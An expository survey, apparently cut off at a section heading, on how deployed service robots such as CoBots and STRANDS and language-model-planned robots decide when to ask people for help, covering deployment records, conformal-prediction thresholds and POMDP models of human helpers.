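# When agents should ask people for help: evidence from deployed service robots

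## Robots that ask for help and the records they left

Mobile service robots are wheeled machines that deliver objects, carry messages, guide visitors or patrol in places where people live and work. They regularly encounter things they cannot handle alone, such as a lift button, a closed door or a chair left in a corridor. Engineers can add hardware and software for each of these or have the robot ask a person. A robot that asks must detect that it needs help, find someone, wait, and have something else to try if nobody comes. Software agents built on language models face similar choices when they lack information or the authority to decide.

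People in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh can use a website to book a CoBot (short for "collaborative robot") to carry, say, a printout from the seventh floor to the ninth. The robot drives itself to the seventh-floor office, announces what it has come for, and waits until someone has loaded the printout and pressed "Done" on its touch screen. It then drives to the lift, which it can't operate by itself because it has no arms.

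In *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2015) describe a robot taking a printout to an office on the ninth floor. At the lifts, the robot asks whoever is standing there to press the up button. Its sensors don't reliably detect which lift has arrived, so it shows the two lifts on its screen and asks the person to pick the one going up. It asks them to hold the door, and drives in. Inside, it asks the person to press the button for the ninth floor and to say when the lift gets there. At the office, it waits for someone to take the printout and press a button. The delivery takes seven human actions, and the robot does all the driving between them.

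### Symbiotic autonomy

The idea behind this design comes from *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010). The paper calls a relationship symbiotic when the robot performs tasks for people and they help it in return. In its formal model, when an action fails, the robot asks a question instead of ending the task. Later CoBot papers call the design symbiotic autonomy and describe the robot as knowing some of its limits, meaning that its designers specified in advance that it cannot open doors or pick things up, and gave it a measure of the uncertainty in its position estimate. The robot asks the people it serves for help with these limits.

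Rosenthal and colleagues propose a symbiotic relationship in which the robot and the person both benefit and neither directs the other. In two older schemes, collaborative control and sliding autonomy, a robot can also ask a person for assistance or confirmation, but the person gets nothing in return.

In practice, the exchange is less mutual than the definition suggests. Veloso and colleagues found that people who had never booked a task also helped the robot at the lift by pressing the button. Helping takes them little effort, since they were about to use the lift anyway, and this probably explains more of their patience than any hope of a future delivery.

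A help request is a message in which a robot or software agent asks a person for information, a decision or a physical action it needs to continue. The robot then carries on with the job itself, whereas in remote control the person takes over the steering. The CoBots had a separate mode for remote control, which Veloso, Biswas and colleagues describe in *CoBots* as a telepresence task in which a distant user picks destinations on a map or in the camera picture and moves the robot around.

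An alarm is different again, because it tells a person about something in the building and the robot needs nothing back. *The STRANDS Project*, by Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, describes a European research project that put robots into security and care sites. Its security robot checked whether fire exits were open and was meant to raise alerts about unusual events. It also asked for help. When something pressed its bumper, a hardware cut-off stopped it from driving, and it had to ask people nearby to push it clear. Another of its routines is a borderline case of asking for help. If someone moved through the office in an unusual way, the robot approached and asked them to confirm their identity on a card reader. It was asking for information, but getting that information was the task, and the robot was not stuck.

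*Help, Anyone?* (2016) separates help that designers plan for from help after a malfunction. Help with the lift is planned, since the CoBot's software marks in advance the places where the robot will need someone. The jammed bumper is a malfunction. Designers can refine the wording of a lift request before the robot is ever used, but a robot with an unexpected fault may be able to give little useful information about what is wrong.

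### What robots ask for

Most of the requests on the CoBot's lift ride are for physical action, as are requests to load an object, make a coffee or step out of the way. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) gives a similar example of delivery robots that cannot press the button at a traffic light. Learning does not remove this kind of need because, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, a robot without arms can never lift a cup of coffee.

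New hardware can remove some of the need for help. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) summarises field tests that Schulze and colleagues reported in 2025, using a wheeled robot that has an arm and can open closed doors and ride lifts. They tested it in a care facility for older people and a university office building, and it completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other. A robot like this needs far less help at the lift than a CoBot did. It still failed some runs at both sites, so its designers have to decide what it should do when it fails.

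Robots also ask people to perceive things for them, such as which lift has arrived or whether the robot is on the ninth floor. Better software can replace some of these questions. The CoBot team trained a classifier to read the illuminated floor number inside the lift and had the robot ask a person when the reading failed.

A common perception problem for robots is working out where they are. The 2010 CoBot estimated its position from the strength of WiFi signals and sometimes lost track. When it did, it asked the visitor it was guiding to click their location on a map of the building. The software then spread its new estimates over a small area around that point to allow for human error.

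Finally, a robot may lack knowledge, such as the way to a place that is not on its map. Jijo-2, an office robot of the 1990s, learned routes by following a person. The IURO project's robot asked pedestrians for directions. Unlike the other things a robot may lack, knowledge need not come from somebody nearby. *Symbiotic Autonomy* (Veloso, 2012) describes robots that consult the web as well as asking people.

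### Whom they ask

A supervisor is a person whose job includes watching or assisting the robot, on site or remotely. The robot does not have to persuade a supervisor to help, and can ask as often as the supervisor's workload allows. But somebody has to employ the supervisor, who may be far away. The CoBots kept this option for emergencies. A robot emailed the research group if it had waited more than five minutes for help.

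An occupant works or lives where the robot operates. Occupants may use its services, which gives some of them a reason to help. The CoBot papers separate "task solicitors", who requested the task and want it to succeed, from "task helpers", who happen to be around when the robot needs something. Occupants are present for much of the day but often busy. Because they return day after day, the robot can ask them repeatedly, and they can tire of being asked. For this reason, *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) includes in its model of each office worker how recently and how often the robot had already asked that person.

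A bystander has no duty towards the robot and no stake in its task. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) uses the term "incidentally copresent persons" for people in public spaces who had no intention of engaging with the robot. A street robot may meet each of them only once, so it has no chance to exhaust or build up their goodwill over many weeks, and on an empty street it has nobody to ask. The bargain in symbiotic autonomy does not apply to bystanders, because the robot does nothing for them.

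The same person can go from bystander to user: a visitor waiting for a lift is a bystander to a passing CoBot, but becomes its user if they spend the day walking beside it as it guides them to meetings.

### The main records

Two projects ran robots for months. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports on four CoBots that worked in two buildings at Carnegie Mellon and at a New York University site. The STRANDS robots worked in an office of the security company G4S and in a care home. The table also includes two shorter CoBot studies because they contain details about help that the long CoBot record lacks.

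| Record | Place | Dates | Scale | What the researchers logged about help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBots, long record (Biswas and Veloso) | Carnegie Mellon; New York University | 17 May 2011 to 18 November 2014 | 1,006 km, 1,279.5 hours, 3,199 runs | Interventions by operators; no separate log of help requests |
| CoBot-2, public deployment (Veloso and colleagues) | Four floors of one office building | Two weeks, two hours each weekday | 8.7 km, 140 tasks | Time spent waiting for people at lifts, at blocked paths and at the start and end of tasks |
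| CoBot as visitor guide (Rosenthal and colleagues) | One floor of a university building | Published 2010 | An 818-metre route with 12 meetings; five visitors on a shorter schedule | Number of questions about location, time spent waiting, visitors' ratings |
| STRANDS (Hawes and colleagues) | Security site in Tewkesbury, England; care home in Vienna | Four deployments in 2014 and 2015 | 104 days, 116 km, 8,444 tasks | Requests for help as one of several recovery behaviours, counted for 2015 |

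The CoBots' 1,279.5 hours come to about one hour a day over the period. Their average run lasted 24 minutes and covered some 310 metres, partly because the robots could not recharge themselves. STRANDS robots docked with their own chargers and averaged about 58 hours a run, and their longest run lasted 28 days. Even in the better deployments, though, they carried out tasks for only a little over half of the hours in which they were allowed to.

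The CoBots also travelled some of their distance without serving anyone. When no task was waiting, they sent themselves to randomly chosen places in the building. That made sense because the 1,000 km was meant to test localisation, the software that works out where the robot is. MIT Technology Review's *Next generation robot needs your help* credited the CoBots with tens of thousands of hours of useful service, but the log supports only a small fraction of that.

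In both projects an "autonomous" run could include human help. The STRANDS team reset its clock only after a failure the system could not recover from, or when an expert had to step in unasked to do something the people on site could not easily do. The run continued when a staff member pushed the robot away from a desk because it had asked for help. This way of counting is reasonable, and arguably right for a robot meant to live among people, but it means the 28 days measure what the robot and the people around it managed together. In 2015 the STRANDS software logged 325 recovery attempts after bumper stops alone, and the robot relied on people to push it free.

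The purpose of the CoBot record also limits what it can show about help. The robots logged motor commands, laser scans, position estimates, people in view of the depth cameras and interventions by operators, among other things. The published list of data streams doesn't include requests to passers-by or their answers, so the long record gives no count of how often the CoBots asked for help or got it. The best-known figures on those points come from two much shorter studies. One is the two-week deployment in the table, in which CoBot-2 was on tasks for nine hours and spent nearly three of them waiting for people. The other is a three-day study of which office workers were available and willing to help. Neither can show how people respond after a year of requests. Even the two-week results could reflect a novelty effect, a change in behaviour that fades as people get used to the robot. In the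 first couple of days, some occupants followed CoBot-2 around to see where it was going.

### What each kind of study can show

Simulation is the easiest method. Researchers can run a planning algorithm through thousands of requests and vary one setting at a time, which would be too disruptive in a real office. But the simulated people behave as the programmers assumed they would, so a simulation can show that one strategy beats another under those assumptions but can't test the assumptions themselves. The CoBot team used its 3D simulator to get rough starting values for the real robots to refine.

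Surveys supply some of those assumptions. Rosenthal and Veloso showed 50 people maps of a building with the robot and possible helpers marked on them, and asked whom the robot should approach. They also asked participants to predict whether they would help after several requests in the same week, which would take a long time to test with a real robot. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues used an online study to model people's helpfulness towards an office robot. A weakness of these studies is that agreeing to help an imaginary robot takes no effort and doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

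In a "Wizard of Oz" field experiment, people meet a real robot and believe that it acts on its own, but a hidden human operator controls it. The operator can make the robot deliver the same request to everyone, or alternate between two versions so that researchers can attribute a difference in response to the wording. These experiments provide good evidence about how people respond, but little evidence about whether the robot could have managed without the operator, because the operator recognised the need for help and chose when to ask.

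Only an unattended deployment tests the whole process of asking for help, with real tasks, real delays and people who have work to do, but nobody controls the conditions. For example, the STRANDS care robot learned when and where people liked to use its information screen, and daily use rose, but Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group. Records of waiting times also leave out everyone who saw the robot and walked on.

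Robots can also be unattended to different degrees. Biswas and Veloso describe the CoBots as "unchaperoned and largely unmonitored", yet developers could inspect a robot through a web page and send it commands. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026), a paper about the staff who step in during public deployments, describes two small humanoid robots that answered questions at the front desk of a university building in 2019. A rare software fault froze the conversation while the robot kept waving its arms, and its joints were overheating by the time a team member arrived to reset it. The repair depended on someone being nearby, and a count of help requests would not include it if the robot never made one.

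Deployments also happen only where a host agrees to them. *Into the Wild* (2025) describes an attempt to place a robot in a university's student services centre in January 2024. The researchers had a date and a manager's agreement, but new managers took over and cancelled the deployment shortly before it was due to start. It took several months to get the project back on track. Records of how people treat robots therefore come from places where someone in charge wanted a robot, or at least did not object to one, and people there may well be more helpful than average.

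## How a robot recognises that it needs help

A robot's software can recognise that it needs help in three ways. Its designers may have programmed in what it cannot do, a sensor or planning program may report that an action has just failed, or the software may estimate that the next action is too likely to be wrong. A robot can use all three, and a CoBot crossing a building uses more than one. Each method can miss a mistake, and the robot then carries on until somebody notices.

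### Limits known in advance

CoBot-2 plans its routes on a graph of the building. The points are offices, kitchens, lifts and other landmarks, and the lines between them are stretches the robot can travel. Each line has a weight that reflects its length, travel time, whether the robot can manage it alone and how much it bothers people nearby. The planner picks the route with the lowest total weight, which may not be the shortest. Veloso and colleagues mention that the planner can favour a corridor whose occupants enjoy watching the robot go by.

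The planner then checks the chosen route point by point and marks a stop wherever the robot can't drive to the next point unaided. At each stop, the robot must get help before it continues. A lift ride has three stops: outside the lift, inside it on the starting floor, and inside it on the destination floor. Before it sets off, the robot therefore has a list of the places where it will need help. A planner can use such a list to prefer routes where helpers are likely to be.

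Marking the stops for help in advance works well for the limits it covers because the robot doesn't have to detect them. It also spares the designers some difficult sensing. For instance, CoBot-2 has a "Done" button, so it doesn't have to recognise whether the right thing is in its basket. But the method is rigid, because the planner marks the same stops whether the lift lobby is crowded or empty.

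A robot with a usable arm can't settle the question before it sets off, because its ability to press a button depends on who is standing in front of the panel. In 2025, a group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built a system for this case around ARMAR-7, a humanoid household robot. Arlt, Reister and colleagues, in *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators*, have the robot score every spot where it might stand to press the button. The score adds up four costs:

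- driving to the spot
- reaching the button from there
- seeing the button from there
- standing close to people

The software rules out any spot inside someone's personal space. If a spot remains, the robot goes there and presses the button itself; otherwise, it asks the person nearest the button to move aside or press it. The robot handles a blocked doorway in much the same way. It first looks for a path through, then drives up to the people in the way to show that it is trying to pass, and speaks only if they don't move. The control program keeps rechecking the scene, so if the lift doors open while the robot is on its way to the button, it heads for the lift instead.

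The researchers compared this mixture with two simpler strategies in simulation, running each 20 times in seven scenarios. The robot that chose between acting and asking succeeded in 91% of runs on average. A robot that never asked succeeded in 47%, and one that relied on people for every button, as a CoBot does, succeeded in 65%. The CoBot-like strategy failed every time in the two scenarios where the call button still had to be pressed and nobody was outside the lift to press it.

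The order changed in the most crowded scenario, where the CoBot-like strategy succeeded in 85% of runs and the mixed one in only 55%. When a person was blocking the panel, the mixed strategy also took about 15 seconds longer, because it asked them to step aside so that the robot could press the button instead of asking them to press it. Arlt and colleagues accept that their robot would do better to ask the person to press the button. The simulated people always cooperated if they could, which favours any strategy that involves asking. Still, the results suggest that a robot designed to ask only as a last resort can end up asking for the wrong thing.

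### Failures the robot detects

A list of a robot's limits can't cover every surprise, such as a chair that someone moved this morning. The STRANDS robots handled such surprises with a program called monitored navigation. Their map was a network of places, and the program checked for failure on each leg of a journey. Each type of failure had its own list of recovery behaviours, such as retrying, backing up or asking for help. The program tried these in order until the robot was moving again. If none worked, it reported the failure to the program that had ordered the journey.

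After a bumper stop, the robot could only ask for help, on its screen and by voice, and it repeated the request until it was free. When the route planner could find no path, the robot could wait and try again, in case the obstacle had been a person who had since walked off. It could also reverse along its route to its last good position, with the depth camera on its head turned backwards, or ask for help repeatedly. When carpet held its wheels, it commanded higher speeds from the motors.

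For the two deployments of 2015, Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery attempt as successful if no new failure followed within one minute or one metre of travel. Attempts succeeded in 177 of 325 cases after a pressed bumper (54%), 707 of 1,700 after a navigation failure (42%) and 16 of 263 on carpet (6%).

These rates understate how well the robots recovered, because they count attempts rather than incidents. A robot that asks four times before someone pushes it free may add three failures and one success to the table. A person may also have pushed the robot clear, but it then hit another desk leg half a metre further on. We therefore can't work out from these rates what share of incidents were resolved, or how often people responded to a request.

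The navigation row also mixes human help with things the robot did alone. Hanheide, in *Adaptive Long-Term Autonomy*, a set of slides about the project, separates them for the security site:

| Recovery behaviour, security site, 2015 | Successful | Unsuccessful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for help after a bumper stop | 134 | 132 | 50% |
| Ask for help after a navigation failure | 173 | 369 | 32% |
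| Reverse to the last good position | 255 | 215 | 54% |
| Wait and retry | 219 | 341 | 39% |

People made 173 of the 647 successful recoveries from navigation failures at that site, or 27%. If bumper stops are included, they made 39% of 781 recoveries. The robot recovered on its own more often than with people's help, even though asking for help was part of the project's design.

Asking for help after a navigation failure has the lowest success rate in the table, but it isn't necessarily the weakest method. The robot tried it last, mostly when waiting and reversing had already failed, and asked whether or not anyone was there to hear. Hanheide reproduces an analysis from the same project in which journeys were more likely to succeed at times of day when people tended to be in the office, reportedly because they could help.

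Subtracting the security figures from the totals for both sites leaves 59 bumper requests at the care home, of which 43 succeeded. This success rate is higher than the office's, but the sample is small, and differences in furniture could explain the gap as easily as differences in people.

The carpet figures show that detecting a failure is of little use without a good response. The software detected the problem 263 times, but the remedy it tried hardly ever worked. Its list of remedies for carpet did not include asking for help, although a push from a passer-by would probably have worked better.

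A robot can also use the failures it detects to learn where it is likely to fail. Most of the successful recoveries at the security site were near doors and desks. The STRANDS software logged the duration and outcome of every leg of a route. It used these logs to estimate how likely each leg was to succeed at a given time of day, and gave priority to routes with a good chance of success. After some weeks in a building, the robot could avoid places where it had got stuck before.

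### Estimated uncertainty

Some errors aren't detected by any sensor. A robot that misreads a floor number drives out of the lift as smoothly as one that reads it correctly. To catch such an error before the robot acts on it, the software needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

CoBot-2's lift-number reader had a simple way of recognising when the robot needed help. The robot pointed its camera at the illuminated panel inside the lift, zoomed in, and ran a separate classifier for each floor number. It took four or five pictures of each number as the lift moved and used the majority result from the last three. If the reader reached thresholds its designers had set beforehand, the robot went back to asking a person.

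A preset confidence threshold is not tied to an error rate. Software that reports 80% confidence may be right only 60% of the time, so a designer who makes the robot ask for help whenever confidence falls below 80% does not know how many mistakes will get through. The problem became more pressing when researchers began using large language models to plan robots' actions, because these models can produce wrong plans with high confidence.

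*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the threshold from a record of the model's past performance. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it in KnowNo, a system for robots that use language models to plan. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the resulting trigger for asking for help as a statistical rule that replaces an uncalibrated threshold.

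### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to choose the right option and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. Comparing single letters avoids a bias that arises when a model compares sentences of different lengths.

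Before the robot goes to work, its designers run a calibration step. They collect *N* scenarios of the kind it will face and label the correct option in each. For every scenario they compute a score:

*score* = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct option)

A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. The designers choose a tolerable error rate ε, sort the scores from low to high, and take the score *q* in position *k*, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose among them.

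If a new scenario comes from the same source as the *N* calibration scenarios, the correct option is among those kept with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The new scenario's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all *N* + 1 scores, so the chance that it is no higher than *q* is at least *k*/(*N* + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model will have given low probabilities to many correct answers during calibration. That raises *q*, which lowers the probability an option needs to be kept, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often.

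In an invented example, the designers have 19 calibration scenarios and tolerate an error rate of 20%, so *k* is (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16. If the sixteenth-lowest score is 0.70, the robot keeps only options with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.48 | 0.35 | Both survive, so it asks |
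| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.90 | 0.04 | One survives, so it acts, correctly |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave", with a confused model | 0.15 | 0.75 | One survives, so it microwaves the metal bowl |

In the last row, the robot makes a dangerous mistake without asking for help. The guarantee allows this because it only limits such failures to an average of at most one scenario in five.

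The basic guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected, so it may not hold for the one they did collect. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and tightened the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets. They also adapted the method to tasks with several steps, which are not independent cases because each step changes what the robot sees next. For these, the researchers treated a whole task as one case and scored it by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step.

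### What the guarantee costs and what it leaves out

KnowNo met its targets but asked for help often. In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. Its plans were right in 76% of the 50 trials, just above the 75% target, while a version that never asked was right in 41%. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In a different test, KnowNo still reached its target with the older language model GPT-3.5, which tended to pick the letters D and E whatever they stood for, but it had to ask in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the researchers' main model.

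The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, 87% of plans were right, but the robot completed only about three-quarters of its tasks. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, the robot can carry out the step it chooses, and the person answers faithfully. People sometimes give robots wrong answers, and the guarantee does not hold when they do.

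Later work has tried to reduce how often robots ask for help. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) started with a small language model that steered an agent through a grid world by choosing among six actions. Without training for the task, the model put high confidence in a wrong action on every test question. Conformal prediction therefore kept all six actions as options every time, and the agent asked for help at every step. This meets the guarantee but saves the person little work.

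Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps. Fine-tuning that also penalised the model for leaving a competing action among the remaining options reduced it to 9.7%. Even this model needed much more help to achieve greater certainty, asking at 1.0% of steps with a target of 85% and at 13.3% with a target of 96%.

A different project dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, have the robot generate ten candidate movements and predict the result of each with a learned simulation of its surroundings. A vision-language model, which handles pictures as well as text, describes the predicted results in words and picks the one that fits the instruction. It can also pick "none of the above". The robot then does one of three things:

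- If one movement survives, it carries it out.
- If several options survive, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" survives, it asks the person to take over and show it how.

KnowNo could not make the last of these requests. A robot that can only ask a person to choose between options cannot proceed when it is unable to carry out any of them.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the model could be overconfident. For example, a user might ask for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten candidate movements go to the right-hand hole, the model picks one with high confidence, without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed. Results improved when the model first listed what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning. Prompting it to reason step by step worked less well because it often led the model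 to treat nearly every request as ambiguous, and clarification rates came close to 100%.

In a task with a real robot arm and a cup, the finished system needed human intervention at a rate of 0.06 per step. The rate was 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. The comparison slightly favours the finished system because it counts answering a clarification question as one step of human effort.

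The most recent of these systems, described in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026), is calibrated on complete tasks. Its model turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, and can draw on a memory of expert demonstrations. A small added network estimates how far the next movement would be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help if the estimate is above a threshold.

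To choose the threshold, the researchers run the robot on a set of calibration tasks with each candidate value and count the failed tasks. They keep only the values whose failure counts are low enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, then pick the one that makes the robot ask for help least often. Running whole tasks is laborious, but looking at single steps would miss how the threshold changes what the robot does and therefore which situations it meets later.

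The system reached its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings and fell just short in the other, with 78.9% against 80%. The network's uncertainty estimate also helped the robot choose when to ask. With one of the models, success averaged 62.8% without help, 65.5% when the robot asked at random moments, and 72.0% when it asked equally often but at moments the network had picked.

The targets were modest, though. In the hardest group of tasks, the same model reached 42.7% against a target of 40% by handing over two-thirds of its decisions. The helper was another trained program that answered every request immediately, which a person would not do.

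### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees hold only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another, or in the same kitchen after new objects, such as metal bowls, are added.

In practice, the method may still work when missions differ somewhat from those used for calibration. Wang and colleagues calibrated their model on grid worlds containing keys, balls, boxes and doors, then tested it on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The plans were correct in 98.1% of missions, above the 95% target. However, the change was mild, because the missions were of the same four types as before.

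Learning can invalidate the guarantee attached to a robot's threshold. When Liu and colleagues add the helper's corrections to the robot's memory, it behaves differently in situations it has met before, so they draw new calibration tasks and choose the threshold again after every update. This takes some computing time in simulation, but on a real robot it would mean running a batch of tasks each time, including some that fail.

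None of these conformal systems has a published record of working for months among people with their own jobs to do, as the CoBots and STRANDS robots have. Researchers tested the conformal systems in simulators, on laboratory tables and in staged scenes, where they could make sure that the new cases resembled the old ones, which they cannot do in an occupied building.

### The robot that is wrong and does not know it

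A robot most needs help when it has made a mistake but its software reports no error. The methods described so far differ in how they handle this case.

A list of known limits doesn't protect a robot against mistakes its designers didn't foresee. The Karlsruhe robot had a careful rule for deciding whether it had room to press a lift button. The rule correctly found that there was room, but on the real robot the press worked only about half the time, depending heavily on how well the researchers had calibrated the arm. The robot also needed to know whether its finger had hit the button. It couldn't check whether the button had responded, so a person had to step in after a failed press.

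A robot can catch a mistake by making an independent check after it acts, as CoBot-2 did when it used the lift. After driving out, it read a marker on the ceiling outside the doors, which was different on each floor. If someone had wrongly told it that it had reached its floor, it detected the mistake at once, planned a new route and asked for help to get back into the lift.

CoBot-2 had no such check at the end of a task. If nobody pressed the button to confirm a delivery, the robot marked the task as complete and moved on. The log could therefore have recorded a success while a printout was still in the robot's basket.

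A robot can detect a failure only if it has a detector for that failure and the detector still works. The STRANDS project has the most useful evidence on this because of how it recorded its runs. A run continued if someone pushed the robot at its request, but ended if an expert intervened without the robot asking. Run length therefore roughly measures how long the robot went without a serious problem that it could neither solve nor report to someone on site.

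In 2014, the two robots' deployments broke up into 36 separate runs, mostly because the software crashed or locked up. No run lasted much more than a week. A program that has locked up can't ask for help, so for 2015 the team made the software restart crashed components automatically and detect when data streams slowed down. The number of runs fell to seven.

Hawes and colleagues report that one of those seven runs ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the team's own software, and four because of faults in other software or in hardware. The longest run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. The same robots had logged well over 2,000 recovery attempts that year, so they were good at noticing the problems their designers had anticipated, but monitored navigation had no entry for any of the problems that ended these seven runs.

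One advantage of conformal prediction is that it can correct for a habitually overconfident model. If the model was confidently wrong during calibration, the threshold changes so that the robot asks for help more often. But the correction applies to the average over many cases. When only one option passes the threshold and it is wrong, the robot cannot distinguish this case from the ones it gets right. Language-model agents in office and software work also misjudge their confidence, often without any calibration step to correct for it.

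Each stage added before the decision also adds a place where an error can go unnoticed. The guarantee in Yuan and colleagues' system assumes that the written descriptions match the movements' real effects. If the learned simulation wrongly shows the block sliding into the hole, the model receives a description of a success and approves the movement.

Researchers can count such silent errors in a laboratory, where they have labelled the right answers, but in a working building a confident mistake is recorded only if somebody notices it. A robot that rarely asks for help may therefore be capable, or it may be missing its own failures. Counting the times people intervened without being asked, alongside the robot's requests, helps to distinguish the two, as the STRANDS team did.

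## Choosing whether to ask, whom to ask and how long to wait

A robot that has recognised a problem still has to decide whether asking for help is worthwhile. It may be able to manage alone, slowly or with some risk, and a request takes time even when nobody answers. If the robot asks, it may have several people to choose from, and it needs a limit on how long to wait. Since the early 2010s, researchers have written mathematical models of these choices. In the first models, people differ mainly in how often they respond. Later ones allow for people who are busy, tired of being asked or somewhere else in the building. Most describe a single robot and leave out cases where several robots need the same helper.

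### Adding helpers to the travel time

The simplest model extends ordinary route planning. A robot that never gets lost can estimate the time for a route by dividing the distance by its speed. A CoBot sometimes lost track of its position, and then it could either ask someone where it was or spend time working it out alone. The CoBot researchers therefore added the expected delay to the driving time:

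*expected time* = *distance* / *speed* + *p* × [*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*]

Here *p* is the chance that the robot will need help on the route, *a* is the availability of a person there, *r* is the time that person takes to respond, and *c* is the time the robot loses if it has to manage alone. On a route with nobody to ask, *a* is 0 and the expected delay is *p* × *c*.

The researchers illustrated the formula with three routes to the same place:

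| Route | Driving time only | With the risk of needing help | With a possible helper on the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Medium | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Long | 5 | 11 | 9.25 |

The short route is best if only distance matters. The risk of needing help adds 8 units of time to the short route and 6 to each of the others, which makes the medium route best. If a person on the long route may be able to help, the expected delay there falls from 6 units to 4.25, and the long route becomes best. For example, the delay would be 4.25 units if the robot were certain to need help, lost 6 units when it had to manage alone, and passed a person who was available half the time and took 2.5 units to respond (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.25).

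In this model, the only drawback of asking is the time it takes the robot. The robot should therefore ask whenever a person is likely to respond faster than it can recover alone, however busy that person is. The model also assumes that every answer is correct.

### People as imperfect sources of information

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) dropped both simplifications in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*. They used a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard way to describe an agent that has to act without knowing exactly what situation it is in. A POMDP lists the possible situations, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each outcome. The agent receives observations, such as sensor readings, that are more likely in some situations than in others,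 and uses them to update the probability it assigns to each situation. Solving the POMDP means finding the action with the highest expected total reward for every set of probabilities the agent might assign.

Earlier researchers had already added a human to such models, but theirs was an "oracle" who was always present, always right and charged the same price for every question. Rosenthal and her co-authors replaced the oracle with people in known places, such as offices. In their model, called a HOP-POMDP (for "human observation provider"), a person can tell the robot where it is but doesn't tell it which way to go. Three numbers describe each person:

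- availability, the probability that the person gives any answer at all
- accuracy, the probability that an answer is correct if the person gives one
- the cost of asking, which the model subtracts from the robot's reward when the person answers

A robot can improve a noisy sensor reading by taking it several times, but under the model's assumptions, asking the same person again would produce the same result. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action it can without asking.

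The paper tests the model on a small invented problem. A robot starts at place 1 and takes action B or action C. Action B leads to place 2 with a probability of 75% and to place 3 otherwise, and action C does the reverse. The robot can't tell places 2 and 3 apart, but the right next step from place 2 is the wrong one from place 3. The right step earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. Each place has a person the robot can ask.

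A robot that never asks guesses that it is in the more likely place and is right 75% of the time. It earns 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points on average, whichever action it starts with.

Now suppose that the person at place 2 answers 70% of requests, the person at place 3 answers 40%, both are always right, and an answer costs 1 point. The expected rewards follow from the probabilities:

| If the robot asks | After action B | After action C |
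|---|---|---|
| Someone answers (worth 9) | 0.625 | 0.475 |
| Nobody answers, and the robot guesses right (worth 10) | 0.225 | 0.450 |
| Nobody answers, and the robot guesses wrong (worth −10) | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| Expected reward | 6.375 | 8.025 |

Asking is better than guessing in both cases. The robot should start with action C, even though C usually takes it to the person who answers less often. After C, the robot's guess is wrong only if it has landed at place 2, where it is most likely to get an answer that corrects it. If it gets no reply after C, it can raise its confidence that it is at place 3 from 75% to 86%, whereas silence after B lowers its confidence that it is at place 2 from 75% to 60%.

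In the paper's own simulations, the best policy averaged 5.577 points over 10,000 runs. This is too far below 8.025 to be due to chance, so the simulated robot must have had different settings or failed to find the policy worked out here.

The calculation also relies on the questionable assumption by Rosenthal and colleagues that people who don't answer weren't bothered, so an unanswered request carries no penalty. They note that this lets the robot take more risks in choosing whom to ask. But somebody who looks up and decides to ignore the robot has still been interrupted, and the robot has lost the time it spent waiting.

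In the small example, a modest penalty for unanswered requests wouldn't change the decision. If an unanswered request also lost the robot 1 point, asking would still be worth 6 points after B and 7.5 after C. After C, the penalty would have to be almost 6 points before guessing was better. The assumption that silence carries no penalty matters more in an office, where it leaves the robot with no reason to stop knocking on the door of someone who never replies.

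#### Learning who answers

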